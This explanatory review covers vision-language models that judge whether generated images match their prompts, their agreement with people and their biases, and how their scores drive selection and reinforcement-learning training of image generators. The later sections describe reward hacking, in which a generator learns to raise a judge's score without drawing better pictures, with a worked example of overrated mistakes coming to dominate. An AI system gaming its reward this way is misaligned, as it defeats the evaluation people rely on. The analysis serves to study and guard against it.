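2. Molmo, an open VLM with 72 billion parameters, answers the questions from the picture.
3. Llama 3 compares the answers with the prompt. It writes whether the failure is present, explains why, and adds a score for ranking pictures.

| Category | What the prompt asks for | What the VLM has to answer |
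|---|---|---|
| Counts | two red apples and three yellow bananas | How many apples? How many bananas? |
| Colour binding | a red sheep driving a white car | What colour is the sheep? And the car? |
| Spatial relations | a puppy balanced on a dog's head | Where are the objects relative to one another? |
| Negation | a park without trees, grass, children or animals | Are there trees? Is there grass? (and so on) |
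| Surreal | a tarantula taking an exam at a school desk | What is surreal or fantastical in the picture? |

Most of these questions do not reveal the expected answer. DSG fails on negated prompts because it always counts "yes" as correct. These questions avoid that problem because Llama 3 can infer from the prompt that the right answer about the trees is "no".

Llama 3 does not receive the image, however. In one example, the prompt specified a sentence for a welcome sign. The VLM read a slightly different sentence, and Llama 3 listed the words that had changed. If the VLM had misread a correct sign, Llama 3 would have explained the nonexistent error just as specifically.

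### How good is 67.4%?

Flux.1-dev, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 medium, and the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 each generated one image per prompt, about 3,750 in all. One person marked each image as showing the failure or not. By these labels, about two thirds of the images failed.

FineGRAIN's verdict matched the label 67.4% of the time on average. VQAScore matched it 57.7% of the time when the researchers counted a score of at least 0.9 as a pass. A different threshold would change VQAScore's figure, and VQAScore was designed to rank images rather than pass or fail them.

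Hayes and colleagues suggest generating pictures until FineGRAIN accepts one, but FineGRAIN is far from reliable, since it misjudges about one picture in three. If a third of the pictures are correct, and FineGRAIN is right 67.4% of the time about both correct and faulty ones, only about half of the pictures it accepts will be correct. That is better than the one third a developer would get without a judge, but someone would still have to check every accepted picture.

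Even this may be too generous, because it is unclear which pictures the 67.4% covers. The researchers say they compared the two judges only on prompts where at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed. That filter should have removed the counting and long-text prompts, since no generator produced a correct picture for either category, but the paper reports results for both. If the 67.4% covers all the pictures, a program that always answered "fail" would have scored about the same, 66.6%. If the filter did apply, that program's score could be quite different, and FineGRAIN's result could be clearly better.

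The results for single categories have the same problem. Hayes and colleagues describe FineGRAIN as close to human performance on counting and long text, but all of those pictures were wrong, so a judge could match people by rejecting them all. VQAScore agreed with people less than 30% of the time on both short and long text. People rejected 69% of the short-text pictures and all of the long-text ones, so VQAScore must have accepted most of the pictures they rejected. Its best category was colour binding, where it agreed with people 84% of the time. People accepted 84% of those pictures, so a judge that accepted everything could have done as well.

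FineGRAIN did poorly on some other categories, such as "surreal", where it disagreed with people on more than half of the pictures. The researchers suggest that this category is less objective than the others. The question may also cause some of the disagreement. The category is for pictures with bizarre elements that nobody asked for, but a prompt can itself ask for something bizarre, such as a tarantula taking an exam. The VLM will then report surreal elements even in a correct picture, and Llama 3 has to guess from the description which of them were unwanted.

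Results were somewhat better in a separate test that compared three VLMs in the second step, on 750 prompts each. The verdicts matched people's 76.5% of the time with Molmo, 75.5% with InternVL3-78B and 74.2% with Pixtral-124B. The small differences suggest that swapping one large open VLM of that time for another would not have helped much.

### Showing the judge the prompt

Hayes and colleagues found that the VLM did worse in some failure categories when they also showed it the original prompt, because it became more likely to confirm that the picture was right. They don't quantify the effect.

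A question can reveal the expected answer in the same way. "Does this figure show three white cups?" gives the judge the number it is supposed to check, while "How many white cups are there?" requires the judge to produce the number itself. VQAScore always uses the first form, since its question includes the whole prompt. The questions in DSG and the yes/no half of TIFA also include the expected count or colour, but only one at a time.

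Hiding the prompt is not always possible. One FineGRAIN prompt describes a very soft ball hitting a brick wall at 1,000 miles per hour, and a VLM cannot infer the ball's intended speed from the picture alone. FineGRAIN's questions about physics and about cause and effect therefore refer to the prompt, which exposes them to the bias that its other questions avoid.

### Checklists and written reasoning

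In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) built two judges for a benchmark of 4,000 Chinese and English prompts. Both judges are given the prompt, but they work in different ways.

The first uses a checklist of 2 to 20 weighted yes/no questions, which the researchers fixed in advance for each prompt. A large general VLM, Qwen3.5-397B, answers them, and the score is the weighted share that the picture passes. The questions are the same for every generator, and a developer can see which ones a picture failed. But a picture can pass every question and still look unnatural or make no sense as a whole.

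The second judge is a VLM that Liang and colleagues trained on reviews by human experts. It writes an overall assessment of the image, lists the faults with penalty points for each, and ends with a score from 1 to 10. They made it always choose the most likely next word, so that the same input should give the same review.

To test the judges, people compared two pictures for each of 2,000 prompts and said which matched the prompt better or whether they were equal. The AUC in the table is a version of AUROC that covers only pairs where both the people and the judge preferred one picture. The last column compares the judge's ranking of 16 generators with the human ranking.

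| Judge | AUC on pairs | Correct when it picked a winner | Average error in a generator's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 65% | 1.88 places |
| Checklist | 0.73 | 66% | 1.75 places |
| Written reasoning | 0.75 | 71% | 1.25 places |

The checklist was barely better than VQAScore at picking the winner. The reasoning judge did clearly better, but it was also the only one of the two new judges trained on human reviews, so its advantage may come from the training rather than the reasoning. The first two measures also leave out pairs that a judge scores as equal, so close cases can drop out for a judge with a ten-point scale but still count for VQAScore.

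### The mistakes of a stronger judge

Agreement can be much higher when the checklist tells the judge what to look for. In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators correctly depict facts that the prompt doesn't state, such as how a convex lens bends parallel rays of light. Their judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a closed model from Google. It received the prompt, the picture and a checklist, with background knowledge and hints about where to look. It marked each item as "pass", "fail" or "not applicable" and gave a short reason. A picture counted as correct only if it passed every required item.

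On 480 pictures from six generators, the judge agreed with people on 94.5% of the items and 88.1% of the pictures. The published error rates imply that a program that always answered "fail" would have been right on about 62% of the pictures, because that share contained a mistake. The judge is clearly better than such a program on this test, but it is not certain that FineGRAIN is better than a constant answer on its own.

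The judge's errors mostly favoured the generators. When it marked an item as failed, people agreed 92% of the time, but it found only 80% of the items that people had marked as failed. It missed nearly three failures for every false alarm. This would fit a judge that tends to say the image matches the prompt, though the study did not test the judge without the prompt.

Yu and colleagues went through the mistakes and describe several kinds:

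- Orientation of people. One item required a bride to have her back to a group of women. In the picture she had her back to the viewer and the women faced her. The judge treated the viewer as the crowd and passed the item.
- Coordinates. An optional item checked whether a diagram marked two points at plus and minus the square root of 5 on the horizontal axis. The judge correctly worked out that this is about 2.236, then stated that the markers were in the right place, which they were not.
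- Excessive strictness about text. A character held a nautical chart with meaningless letters on it as decoration. The judge treated them as a real inscription and failed an optional item about text because they were gibberish.
- Duplicates. The judge passed an item once it had found one correct instance, even if there were wrong ones as well.

A judge with the last habit might find three white cups in the picture of four and stop there. In the second example, the written reason calculates correctly from a false observation. Someone who reads only the reason would probably believe it, so anyone checking such a judge has to look at the picture too.

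Agreement was lower on relations between objects, at 89.3% of 774 items. Removing the judge's knowledge hints, the category label and the directions about where to look lowered item accuracy by only 2 points, so most of the judge's success came from the VLM and the questions themselves.

### Two judges, the same pictures

*Blending Concepts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two models, the open Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4, to judge the same pictures of visual metaphors, such as a globe made of melting ice cream. Both models answered multiple-choice questions about what each picture showed and meant, and rated it from 1 to 5 on three scales. On 200 pictures that people had also assessed, the multiple-choice answers were 80.2% accurate for Qwen and 81.2% for GPT-5.4, with each possible answer counting equally however common it was.

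The judges ranked the eleven generators almost identically on these questions. The only difference was that two neighbours near the bottom, FLUX.1-dev and Bagel, changed places. But the scores themselves were far apart for the weaker generators:

| Generator | Score from Qwen3.5-27B | Score from GPT-5.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 0.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 0.7 |
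| Qwen-Image | 74.9 | 79.6 | 4.7 |
| Bagel | 67.0 | 76.6 | 9.6 |
| OmniGen2 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 12.3 |

Both judges' scores gave the same answer about which generator was better, but the gap between the best and the worst was 24 points with one judge and 12 with the other.

The comparison is also a small test of whether judges prefer images from their own company's generator. GPT-5.4 and Qwen both ranked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 first and Qwen-Image fifth. GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI's generator a smaller lead over Nano Banana 2 than Qwen did, both on the questions (0.3 points versus 0.6) and on the ratings (0.10 versus 0.19). In the study by Yu and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana 2 ranked first with Gemini as the judge and stayed first when GPT 5.5 replaced it.

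These tests show no sign that a judge favors generators from its own family enough to change their rank, but they cannot rule out a smaller preference. Nano Banana 2 may have been the best generator, in which case a few extra points from a judge of the same family would not have changed its rank.

### Choosing between two pictures

Some judges compare two pictures and say which is better. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of pictures or answers for which experts had stated a preference, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation. The paper reports that, across the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts 75% to 80% of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% to 75%, and GPT-4o, then a widely used judge, 59%. People agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time, and guessing would agree half the time.

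The researchers kept only pairs on which experts largely agreed, which raises the human figure. It also makes the models' errors harder to attribute to differences in taste. The preferences reflect more than faithfulness to the prompt, so these figures do not measure the same thing as the agreement rates for FineGRAIN and KnowVis.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives results for the text-to-image pairs alone:

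| Judge | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | 66.0% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |

Researchers trained five of the eight on human preferences: PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and the two versions of UnifiedReward, one of which reasons in words first. HPSv3 reached 76.9% on a test set from its own project, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but was 15 points behind it here. FGA-BLIP2 also fell behind outside its own dataset. The UnifiedReward version that reasons did 6 points better than the other, although their training also differs.

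Qwen3-VL-8B, which GenEval 2 uses to answer its questions about single atoms, did worst of the three general VLMs. A small VLM can apparently be good enough at answering questions like "How many cows are there?" and still be poor at comparing two whole images.

When a judge compares two pictures, its answer can depend on which one comes first. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measured the gap between a judge's preferences in the two orders, which would be 0 for an unbiased judge. The VLMs it tested had gaps of 30.2 to 34.6 points, and larger models were no better than smaller ones.

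Written criteria reduced this bias. The gap fell only slightly, to between 27.8 and 31.6 points, when the VLM made up its own criteria before comparing the pictures. It fell much further, to between 8.9 and 10.3 points, when the VLM derived criteria from a few pairs that people had labelled and discarded any that did not reproduce the human choice. The large bias therefore did not come from a fixed limit on what these VLMs could see, though some of it remained even with the best instructions.

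A simpler precaution is to ask twice with the pictures swapped and to distrust any verdict that changes. Liang and colleagues do something similar when judging image quality. They show their judge the new picture beside a reference picture several times, swapping left and right, and combine the votes. This multiplies the computation, but a judge that always picks the left-hand picture then produces ties instead of wrong winners. Picture order doesn't affect judges that look at one picture at a time, such as FineGRAIN and the checklists.

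### When the same judge gives different answers

A closed judge can change without notice, and even an unchanged one may answer differently on a second run. Yu and colleagues repeated their evaluation with the same Gemini model and the same settings, and then with two other closed judges:

| Judge | Items matching people's labels | Failed items found | Pictures matching people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
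| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, first run | 94.5% | 80.2% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, second run | 91.7% | 74.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.2% | 73.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 91.3% | 69.1% | 84.8% |

The judge scored nearly 5 points lower on whole pictures in the second run, which left it no better than its two substitutes. Yu and colleagues did not establish the cause. Google may have changed the model, or the answers may vary from run to run. The first result may also have been slightly inflated, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions on half of the 480 pictures.

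The ranking of ten generators changed about as much between the two Gemini runs as it did when another model replaced Gemini as the judge. The top two generators were the same each time. In the second run, Qwen Image 2.0 rose from fifth to third and Wan 2.7 Pro dropped from sixth to eighth. A lead of one or two places may therefore be due to variation between runs rather than a difference between the generators.

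Chen and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-27B as their main judge partly because anyone can download it and repeat the evaluation. With an open model, researchers can keep the exact version and make it always choose the most likely next word, which removes the two most obvious sources of variation. On their pictures, Qwen's agreement with people was only one point lower than GPT-5.4's. The gap between open and closed models was larger on the expert pairs of *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, where the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 64%, at least 11 points below Gemini 3 Pro.

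## Choosing and training with the judge's score

Developers can use a judge to improve generated pictures as well as grade them. They can generate several candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, fine-tune a generator on pictures that passed a check, or train it by reinforcement learning to raise the score. A wrong choice among candidates gives the user one bad picture, but training on the judge's mistakes can affect every picture the generator makes afterwards.

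### Picking the best of several pictures

*GenAI-Bench* tested selection on 800 of its prompts. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL) each generated nine pictures per prompt, and three people rated every picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched. Each scorer then picked one picture per prompt, and its result was the average human rating of its picks. Because people gave those ratings, a scorer could not improve its result by overrating a picture.

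| Picked from nine by | DALL-E 3, basic prompts | DALL-E 3, advanced prompts | SD-XL, basic prompts | SD-XL, advanced prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 4.51 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 3.02 |
| CLIPScore | 4.53 | 3.73 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| DSG | 4.61 | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.11 |
| PickScore | 4.60 | 3.81 | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| VQAScore | 4.62 | 4.05 | 4.06 | 3.29 |
| Human ratings | 4.89 | 4.46 | 4.41 | 3.70 |

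VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 as its backbone, did best in every column. Over all prompts, choosing from three pictures raised the average by 0.13 for each generator, and choosing from nine raised it by 0.22 for DALL-E 3 and 0.26 for SD-XL. For DALL-E 3, most of the gain came from advanced prompts, probably because its pictures for basic prompts were already good. The advanced group combines counting with comparison, negation and other skills, so these results do not show how often selection corrects a wrong count.

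The researchers describe VQAScore as two to three times as effective as the other scorers. That holds for DALL-E 3, where the next best scorer gained 0.09. With SD-XL, PickScore gained 0.17, so VQAScore was only about one and a half times as effective. DSG did poorly with SD-XL, perhaps because it gave many of the nine pictures tied scores.

More candidates help only if the scorer is good enough. On advanced prompts for DALL-E 3, CLIPScore's picks averaged 3.79 with three candidates and 3.73 with nine, which is worse than picking at random. A larger set is more likely to include an image that the scorer badly overrates and therefore picks.

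Picking pictures by VQAScore achieved about 40% of the gain from picking them by people's own ratings. The true share is probably higher, because the last row of the table uses the same ratings to pick the pictures and to measure them. Some of those pictures won because their raters happened to be generous, which inflates the gain from people's ratings.

### Adjusting the starting noise

Most image generators turn random noise into a picture, so changing the noise changes the picture. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) uses this to search for better pictures without retraining the generator. It draws five samples of noise, adjusts each one 50 times in the direction that raises a total reward, and keeps the picture with the highest total. The reward adds up the scores from two preference scorers, HPS and ImageReward, and two scorers that use VQA models, VQAScore and DA Score.

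This depends on the scorers more than picking from nine does, because every adjustment is made to raise the score. It still worked well in a human study on 200 prompts. Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.75 for SD-Turbo and from 0.62 to 0.79 for SDXL-Turbo. For prompts that specify a number of objects, they rose from 0.45 to 0.71 for SD-Turbo and from 0.44 to 0.66 for SDXL-Turbo.

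Kasaei and colleagues also tried each scorer as the only reward and measured the results with a separate automatic benchmark. VQAScore did worst of the four on average, although it had been the best scorer for selection in *GenAI-Bench*. The two studies used different generators and measures, so this is weak evidence that the ranking reverses when scorers are used as rewards, but it is a reason to test a score in the way it will be used.

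### Fine-tuning on pictures that pass

An early way to train on a judge's answers was to let it decide which pictures the generator should imitate. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSync*, did this in four steps:

1. The generator draws eight pictures for each of 28,250 prompts, which Google's PaLM 2 wrote.
2. BLIP-2, a VQA model, answers TIFA-style questions about each picture, and another model, VILA, rates how attractive it is.
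3. A filter keeps pictures that score at least 0.9 on the questions and 0.6 on attractiveness. If several pictures for a prompt pass, it keeps the most attractive one.
4. The generator trains on the surviving pictures and their prompts.

Sun and colleagues ran this cycle three times. In the first round, just over a quarter of the prompts had an image that passed, and the share rose in later rounds.

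The prompts had about ten questions each, so a picture could pass with one unexpected answer. A picture of four white cups to the left of a red teapot could therefore enter the training set for the prompt with three cups, even if BLIP-2 counted the cups correctly. Choosing the most attractive of the passing pictures would do nothing to remove it.

The gains for SD-XL were small, but several judges found them:

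| Test | Judge | Before | After | Also the training judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2 | 83.5 | 85.2 | yes |
| TIFA | PaLI | 90.1 | 92.0 | no |
| DSG-1k | PaLI | 83.4 | 86.3 | no |
| DSG-1k | people | 70.9 | 74.3 | no |

The gain was slightly larger when PaLI or people judged the pictures than when BLIP-2 did. It should have been smaller if the generator had only learned to draw pictures that BLIP-2 misreads. PaLI's scores for how many questions the pictures passed differed from the human raters' scores by about 12 points, as in the original DSG study, but both showed nearly the same improvement.

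Sun and colleagues first asked people which of two pictures better matched the prompt, but the raters disagreed too often for the answers to be useful. They then had raters answer about eight separate questions per picture.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Filtering only divides pictures into those worth imitating and those to discard. Reinforcement learning uses the score itself, and also teaches the generator what to avoid. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. Each round of training works as follows:

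1. The generator draws a group of pictures for one prompt.
2. The judge gives each picture a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the picture's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the generator to make the steps that led to pictures with a positive advantage more likely, and those that led to a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment.

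With Rᵢ for the reward of picture i, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four pictures get rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

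Suppose that all four pictures match the prompt equally well and deserve 0.8, but the judge scores one 0.1 too high for its warm lighting and another 0.1 too low for its cold lighting. Training then pushes the generator towards warm lighting as strongly as it would push it towards the right number of cups in a group with rewards from 0 to 1. Even if the judge makes only the first error, so that the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the overrated picture gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

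A scoring error that is the same for every picture in the group does not affect training. If all four pictures show four cups instead of three and the judge gives each of them 0.8, no picture is above or below the average, so the generator learns nothing about counting from this prompt, right or wrong. A judge's scores can be a usable reward even if they are all too high, as long as they rank pictures for the same prompt correctly.

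Telling the images in a group apart becomes harder as training goes on. When the generator draws nearly every picture well, the real differences within a group are small, so the judge's errors account for more of the differences in their scores. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of groups, but errors that depend on something visible, such as the lighting, do not.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

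Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from the model it was before training:

training objective = (gain from making high-advantage pictures more likely) − β × D_KL(current generator ‖ starting generator)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the two generators behave and is 0 if they behave identically. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty discourages large changes to the generator unless they raise the reward enough to outweigh it, but it contains no information about which pictures match their prompts.

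In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without it. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, a flow-matching model, which turns noise into a picture through a fixed series of small steps. GRPO uses the probability of each step, so they added a little randomness to every step. The KL divergence at each step is then a scaled squared distance between the two generators' predictions.

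The reward in this experiment came from GenEval's detector-based judge. The table also includes two automatic scores on separate prompts, DeQA for image quality and ImageReward for human preference.

| Generator | GenEval | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

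Both trained generators reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the one trained without the penalty produced much worse pictures. GenEval scores did not reflect this because the benchmark checks only objects, counts, colours and positions. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore as the reward, image quality did not drop without the penalty, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave almost the same result. The penalty prevented both problems but made training take longer.

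### One judge for training and testing

Flow-GRPO's rise from 0.63 to 0.95 is one of the largest gains reported for any of these methods, but the same judge produced both the reward and the test score. Liu and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the training set, so the gain did not come just from memorising prompts, but the judge can still make the same errors on new prompts.

Suppose a generator draws 100 pictures, 60 of them correct. The judge accepts those 60 and 10 wrong ones, so the score is 70. After training, the score is 90. The generator may now draw 80 correct pictures, with the judge still accepting 10 wrong ones. Or it may still draw 60 correct pictures, along with 30 wrong ones of a kind the judge accepts. The score is the same in both cases, so only a different judge or a human check could tell them apart.

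GenEval's detector rejects many correct pictures from newer generators, so part of the gain in GenEval score could also come from pictures that are easier for the detector to recognise.

Other tests suggest that much of Flow-GRPO's gain is real. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and its own automatic judges, the score for object positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and the score for object counts from 0.593 to 0.675. Colour and shape scores rose by about 0.04, and the texture score fell by 0.01. The large gain in positions may be partly because position prompts were the most common kind in training.

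Liu and colleagues also trained a generator on 60 kinds of object, and its GenEval score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. They trained another generator to draw two to four objects, and its accuracy with five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. GenEval's judge measured these gains too, so they show that the skill carries over to new prompts but not that people would see the same improvement.

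A detector does have advantages as a reward. It counts boxes instead of answering a question that suggests a number, so it has no tendency to say "yes". Its reward for counts is also graded:

reward = 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested

If the prompt asks for three cups, an image with four would score 0.67 and an image with five would score 0.33, so the generator gets a higher reward the closer it comes to the right count. But this kind of detector can only reward objects it can identify and draw a box around, while a VLM can judge almost any prompt.

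*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used a new VLM reward to train generators on Pick-a-Pic prompts, then tested them on GenEval, whose detector had no part in the reward. The new reward led its competitors on that benchmark throughout training.

### T2I-R1: several judges at once

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, combined several kinds of judge. They trained Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can produce both text and pictures, to write a plan of the picture before drawing it. GRPO then rewarded or discouraged the plan and the picture together, in groups of eight. Jiang and colleagues tested four rewards:

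- HPS, a preference scorer, rates the whole picture.
- An object detector checks whether the objects are there and, where the prompt specifies them, their number or position.
- GIT, an older VQA model, gets a short question about each object and its attributes, such as "a red dog?". The reward is the average of P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no")).
- A VLM that the researchers fine-tuned to say whether a picture matches its prompt gets the whole prompt. Its reward is a yes-probability, much like VQAScore.

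For "three white cups to the left of a red teapot", GIT would get the questions "white cups?" and "red teapot?", neither of which mentions the number. The detector's formula has one case for prompts with a spatial relation and another for prompts with a number, so for a prompt with both, it apparently checks only the position or only the number. If it checks the position, the picture with four cups could get the maximum score from both judges.

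The table gives scores on the original T2I-CompBench, for generators trained with different rewards:

| Reward | Colour | Spatial relations | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Janus-Pro-7B) | 0.636 | 0.206 | 0.356 |
| Preference | 0.813 | 0.238 | 0.390 |
| Detector | 0.742 | 0.304 | 0.387 |
| VQA | 0.817 | 0.297 | 0.405 |
| Fine-tuned yes/no | 0.782 | 0.330 | 0.396 |
| Preference, detector and VQA | 0.813 | 0.338 | 0.399 |
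| All four | 0.760 | 0.280 | 0.392 |

In T2I-R1, each reward mostly improved what it measures. The detector improved colour least, which it does not check, and the preference scorer improved spatial relations least. Adding the fine-tuned VLM to the other three rewards made every result in the table worse, and the final model does not use it.

The benchmark's judges differed from the training judges but work in similar ways, with a VQA model for colours and a detector for positions. Many of the training prompts also came from the benchmark's own training set. A more independent test used GenAI-Bench's prompts and VQAScore, which was not one of the training rewards. The average VQAScore rose from 0.84 to 0.88 on basic prompts and from 0.65 to 0.73 on advanced ones, with counting up from 0.73 to 0.81.

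Eight graduate students ranked pictures from four versions of the generator by attractiveness alone, with 3 points for the best and 0 for the worst. The version with the final combination of rewards averaged 2.06, and one version with a single reward averaged 0.22. The results table attributes the 0.22 to the VQA reward, but the description of the study does not match the table's rows, so the score may belong to the detector reward. Either way, a generator with good benchmark scores produced pictures that people usually ranked last.

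Jiang and colleagues averaged several rewards partly to keep the generator from exploiting the flaws of any one judge. Averaging can only help with flaws that the judges do not share, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used rewards share a blind spot.

### RewardDance: beating a reference picture

In *RewardDance*, a ByteDance project, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM judge to compare two pictures for the same prompt. The judge gets both pictures, the prompt and a list of criteria, and answers whether the new picture is better than a reference. The reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes". Before training, the generator makes up to 16 pictures, and the judge compares them in pairs to find the best one, which becomes the reference.

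The training method was reward feedback learning (ReFL) rather than GRPO. ReFL traces the reward back through the image to the generator and adjusts the generator in the direction that would raise the reward fastest. This demands even more of the judge, because training depends on how tiny changes in the image affect the score, not just on which of several images scored higher.

Wu and colleagues tried judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Human evaluators then checked whether the trained generators' pictures showed the key elements of 240 prompts:

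| Judge used in training | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 4 billion | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 73.6 | 84.8 |

This is good evidence that a larger judge makes a better training target, because the gain was measured with something other than the judge used in training. With the largest judge, scores from GenEval's detector also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream 3.0.

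The form of the reward mattered less. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that scored single pictures, replacing a numerical output with a yes-probability raised Seedream's result from 80.7 to 81.0. Adding the reference picture raised it to 81.6. With 240 prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Training the judge on written reasons produced a clearer gain, to 83.6.

### Does a high reward variance show resistance to hacking?

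Wu and colleagues also report that late in training, rewards from large judges still varied a lot, while those from small judges had settled into a narrow range. They conclude that large judges resist reward hacking, in which a generator raises its reward without drawing better pictures. They argue that a generator that has found a trick will use it everywhere, so its pictures will all look alike and get the same high reward.

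But the variance of the rewards depends on the judge as well as the pictures. If a small judge gives two pictures 0.45 and 0.55, and a large one gives the same pictures 0.05 and 0.95, the variance is 81 times as high with the large judge. A judge that scored at random would keep a high variance throughout training but would be useless as a reward.

Low variance does not prove hacking either, because a generator that learned to beat the reference every time would have rewards that were all close to 1. The smallest judge's rewards varied least, yet the human scores in the table rose after training with that judge.

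Two other measurements would test the claim better. People could rate pictures from several points in training, and if their ratings fell while the reward rose, that would be a clear sign of reward hacking. The researchers could also measure the variety of the pictures. Jiang and colleagues did this for T2I-R1 with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. For sets of ten pictures per prompt, the score was 6.98 before training. It fell to 6.26 after training without written plans and rose to 8.20 after training with them.

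### VLM rewards in the image models of 2026

Developers of several recent image models report using VLM judges in training. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen VLMs to give separate rewards for faithfulness, aesthetics and portraits. They then trained the generator Qwen-Image-2.0 with these rewards, using a form of GRPO.

Each judge assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, and the reward is the average rating weighted by these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5 give a reward of 4.2. Like the yes-probability, this graded reward leaves fewer ties within a group.

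The faithfulness judge prioritizes the presence and number of objects, then attributes, then spatial relations and finally actions. A picture that fails on the most important points gets a low score however good the rest is. The picture with four cups, which scored 0.83 as an average of six atoms, should therefore get a low reward here. Accurate counting is especially important because a judge that miscounts the objects in a correct picture will also give it a low reward.

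The trained generator gained 78 points in a public arena, so under the usual formula for such ratings it would win about 61% of votes against the untrained version. This gain comes from votes, not from the judges used in training, but votes depend on how images look as well as how faithfully they match the prompt, and two of the three training rewards were for appearance. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the visible improvement mainly as better texture and realism, so the arena result is little evidence of whether the generator is better at drawing the requested number of objects.

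*WeLM-Image* (2026) uses four VLM judges to assess faithfulness, aesthetics, rendered text and naturalness. The faithfulness judge uses a list of criteria and sees all the pictures for a prompt together. Judging them together suits GRPO, which depends only on differences between scores within the group, and it may help the judge apply the same standard to every picture. However, the order of the pictures could affect the result, as it does when VLMs compare two pictures.

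The judge in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) rates each picture separately, giving a whole number from 0 to 10 for each aspect mentioned in the prompt, with 6 as a normal pass. If four equally good pictures all get an 8, the generator learns nothing from them. If the judge mistakenly gives one of them a 7, that picture's advantage is −1.73, the largest magnitude possible in a group of four.

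## When training exploits the judge

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which performance on the true goal must get worse. Suppose a generator asked for three cups learns to draw four that overlap, so that the judge counts three. Its reward rises, but it draws the right number no more often than before. This is reward hacking under the first definition, but under the stricter one only if the pictures are worse than they were before training.

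### How rare mistakes become common

Researchers usually measure how well a judge agrees with people on pictures from generators trained without that judge. Training a generator on the judge's scores makes high-scoring pictures more common, including any that the judge overrates.

In an invented example, 30% of a generator's pictures for a prompt are correct and get a reward of 0.9, while 69.9% are wrong and get 0.3. The other 0.1% are also wrong but get 1.0 because they have a feature that the judge overrates. In a test on ordinary pictures, this flaw would affect one picture in a thousand.

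Now suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible result has a simple form:

new share of a kind of picture = old share × exp(reward / β), rescaled so that all shares add up to 1

| β | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Overrated mistakes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.48 |
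| 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.1% | 0.2% | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 66.9% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 1.00 |

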